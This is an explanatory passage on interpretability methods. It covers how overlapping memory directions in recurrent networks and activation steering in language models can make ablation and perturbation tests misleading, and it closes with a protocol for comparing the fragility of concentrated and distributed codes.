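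Overlap causes two kinds of error. An input can leak into the output at the wrong time if its current direction is not perpendicular to the readout, and two inputs together can produce the same hidden state as a third input that never arrived. Both errors matter less when most inputs are zero, because the network then holds fewer items in memory at once.

A ReLU on the output lets the network avoid the leakage by turning every negative total into zero, so an item whose direction points away from the readout contributes nothing to the output by itself. Sharma and colleagues found that, when nonzero inputs were rare, networks with ReLU neurons put all the waiting items in the half of the space that points away from the readout and left only the item that was due outside it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the formula behind this prediction is an approximation for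 rare, non-negative inputs. When nonzero inputs were common, networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU output did not exploit this half of the space. A positive item and a negative one could then be present together, and the negative one would cancel the output.

We can work out what removing a direction would do to the networks of Sharma and colleagues, although they did not remove any. Suppose three items lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. Projecting out the first item's direction erases that item, shortens the other two to 87% of their length, and leaves those two pointing in exactly the same direction. The hidden state then contains only their sum, so no later step can separate them. An experimenter who tested sequences with one nonzero input at a time would miss most of this damage, because two items cannot be confused when only one is present.

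A test can also mislead if the output is checked too soon. An item held in the free half of the space has no effect on the output until it is due, so removing it changes nothing at first, and the direction appears unused.

Networks can also drop items when they lack space. Sharma and colleagues gave a network of two neurons five inputs of unequal importance. It kept all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with two steps, and one with three or five steps. An input is useless unless the network can hold it for the whole delay, so the network either stores it throughout or not at all. In each case, the two neurons held between four and six directions. If two networks store different numbers of items, comparing the damage from one removal provides little evidence about how they arrange each item.

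A network with enough dimensions can store variables without overlap. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021), networks that had to report the orientations of two lines stored them in perpendicular subspaces. Removing the activity in one subspace should then spare the other orientation, at least initially. But spare dimensions do not guarantee separation. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) found that, in most models, the directions that distinguish object features were less perpendicular inside the recurrent network than in its input.

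### States the network never visits

A large enough shift can damage any memory, whether or not the network uses that direction for storage. Suppose a tanh neuron's input total is 0.5 for one stored value and −0.5 for the other, so its activations differ by 0.92. If an intervention adds 5 to both totals, they still differ by 1, but tanh is nearly flat in that range. The activations become 0.99997 and 0.9998, and the distinction is practically gone.

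Replacing a neuron's activity with its mean does not always avoid the problem. The earlier neuron with two stable states has a mean activity of 0 if both states are equally common, so mean replacement does the same harm as deletion.

Language models provide a well-measured example. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied what happens when an experimenter pushes the activity passed between a model's layers along the output direction of a single neuron. These are not recurrent networks of the kind discussed so far, but the mechanism is general. Later layers first normalize the activity, which discards its length and keeps its direction. A push therefore matters only through how far it rotates the activity. Let g be the length of the push divided by the length of the activity. If the two start out perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the pushed activity and the neuron's direction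 is

g / √(1 + g²).

The cosine between the activity and the neuron's direction is 0.71 at g = 1 and 0.995 at g = 10. At g = 10, the activity therefore points almost entirely along that direction and hardly depends on the input.

One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B can switch the model from addition to multiplication. With pushes below about 0.3 times the length of the activity vector, the model still added. From there to about 1.1 times, it multiplied, and with larger pushes its output started to break down. An experimenter who tested only one strength would have concluded that the neuron was irrelevant if the push was small, or merely destructive if it was very large.

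A push of fixed size is particularly misleading because the length of the activity vector varies between models and grows with depth, so the same push can be mild in a late layer and overwhelming in an early one. Liu made this mistake with another neuron in the same model. A fixed-size push had produced repetitive text, so Liu predicted that the neuron's apparent control was an artifact. Tests with a range of calibrated pushes then showed that pushing the neuron in the negative direction could control the model's behaviour coherently.

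Relying on gradients instead of large pushes can hide a neuron's importance. When Liu ranked 61 neurons by local gradient, the multiplication neuron came last because a tiny push along its direction barely changes the output. It noticeably affects the output only when the push is large enough for the curvature of the model's response to matter. A direction with low output sensitivity is therefore safe against small shifts, but it still has to be tested with shifts of ordinary size.

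### Concentration scores and fragility

Liu also tested whether models with more concentrated activity are easier to break. For each of eight language models, Liu measured the participation ratio of the activity, then pushed the activity along the directions of random neurons until the model's text became highly repetitive. The last column gives the length of the push at that point, as a multiple of the length of the activity.

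| Model | Participation ratio | Push that breaks the output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.1 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.4 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.7 | 1.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 27.5 | 1.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 184 | 1.79 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.67, which is not statistically significant with eight models. It also depends heavily on the two extremes, falling to 0.5 without Gemma and to 0.2 without both Gemma and Mistral. Only Gemma, whose activity lies almost entirely along one dimension, is clearly fragile. Phi's activity is also quite concentrated, yet Phi withstands about as much as Qwen3-4B. Between ratios of 5 and 28, the score barely predicts how large a push a model can take.

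Even Gemma is fragile only to pushes that an experimenter adds from outside. It normalizes the output of each block of neurons before adding it to the activity, which limits the effect any one neuron can have. The output breaks down at a cosine of about 0.30, but the cosine stayed at or below 0.19 whatever value Liu gave a single neuron, and the text remained coherent.

A participation ratio cannot measure fragility because it leaves out output sensitivity, which is half of the removal formula. For example, the amplifying chains in Qian and Pehlevan's work have a low ratio even though they have many influential directions. Dinc and colleagues describe the reverse case, proving that a single latent variable can produce activity in a number of directions proportional to the number of neurons, because each neuron responds to it in its own nonlinear way. Such activity would have a high participation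 ratio, but a shift along the one direction given by the encoding weights could still change the stored value.

### A protocol for comparing two networks

The steps below test whether a network with a concentrated code is more fragile than one with a distributed code. Each step guards against a particular mistake.

| Step | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Match the networks' accuracy on the same task | Blaming the code for a difference that existed before any damage |
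| Measure spread over neurons and over directions | Taking one kind of concentration for the other, or treating either as a measure of fragility |
| Scale shifts to the typical activity along each direction, and use several sizes | Mistaking the effect of an abnormal state for the loss of information |
| Test random, high-variance, readout and most-sensitive directions | Assuming that the network uses whatever is prominent or easy to decode |
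| Apply each intervention once and at every step | Calling a direction unnecessary when the network has merely restored it |
| Report graded error as well as accuracy, separately for each stored item | Missing lost reserves, or damage to items that share the direction |
| Repeat everything with several random seeds | Mistaking one network's solution for a property of its type of code |

Two networks that both score close to 100% are hard to match on accuracy, because they can have similar scores but differ in how narrowly they succeed. Including some difficult trials helps. Lakretz and colleagues' number neurons, for instance, mattered most in sentences with a misleading second noun.

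The researcher should report shifts in absolute units as well as relative to typical activity, because scaling can hide a real weakness, such as that of the first link in the doubling chain. Scaled shifts show how well a network tolerates disturbances proportional to its normal activity, but shifts in absolute units are needed to test its tolerance of noise that does not shrink with the signal.

The researcher has to recompute the most sensitive direction for each starting step of the intervention and, in a nonlinear network, for each input. The researcher then has to check that direction against the measured effect of larger shifts.

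Testing several perturbation sizes and recording the error at each position could reveal an onion code, which none of the listed directions would reveal by itself. If larger shifts along one direction damage earlier positions, as in the toy model, the network may encode order by size. Swapping activity between two sequences, as He and colleagues did, is a useful further test.

The number of seeds should reflect how much solutions vary. Only one of the 30 parity networks needed four neurons to carry the answer, so a researcher who trained five of them would have had a one-in-six chance of including it.
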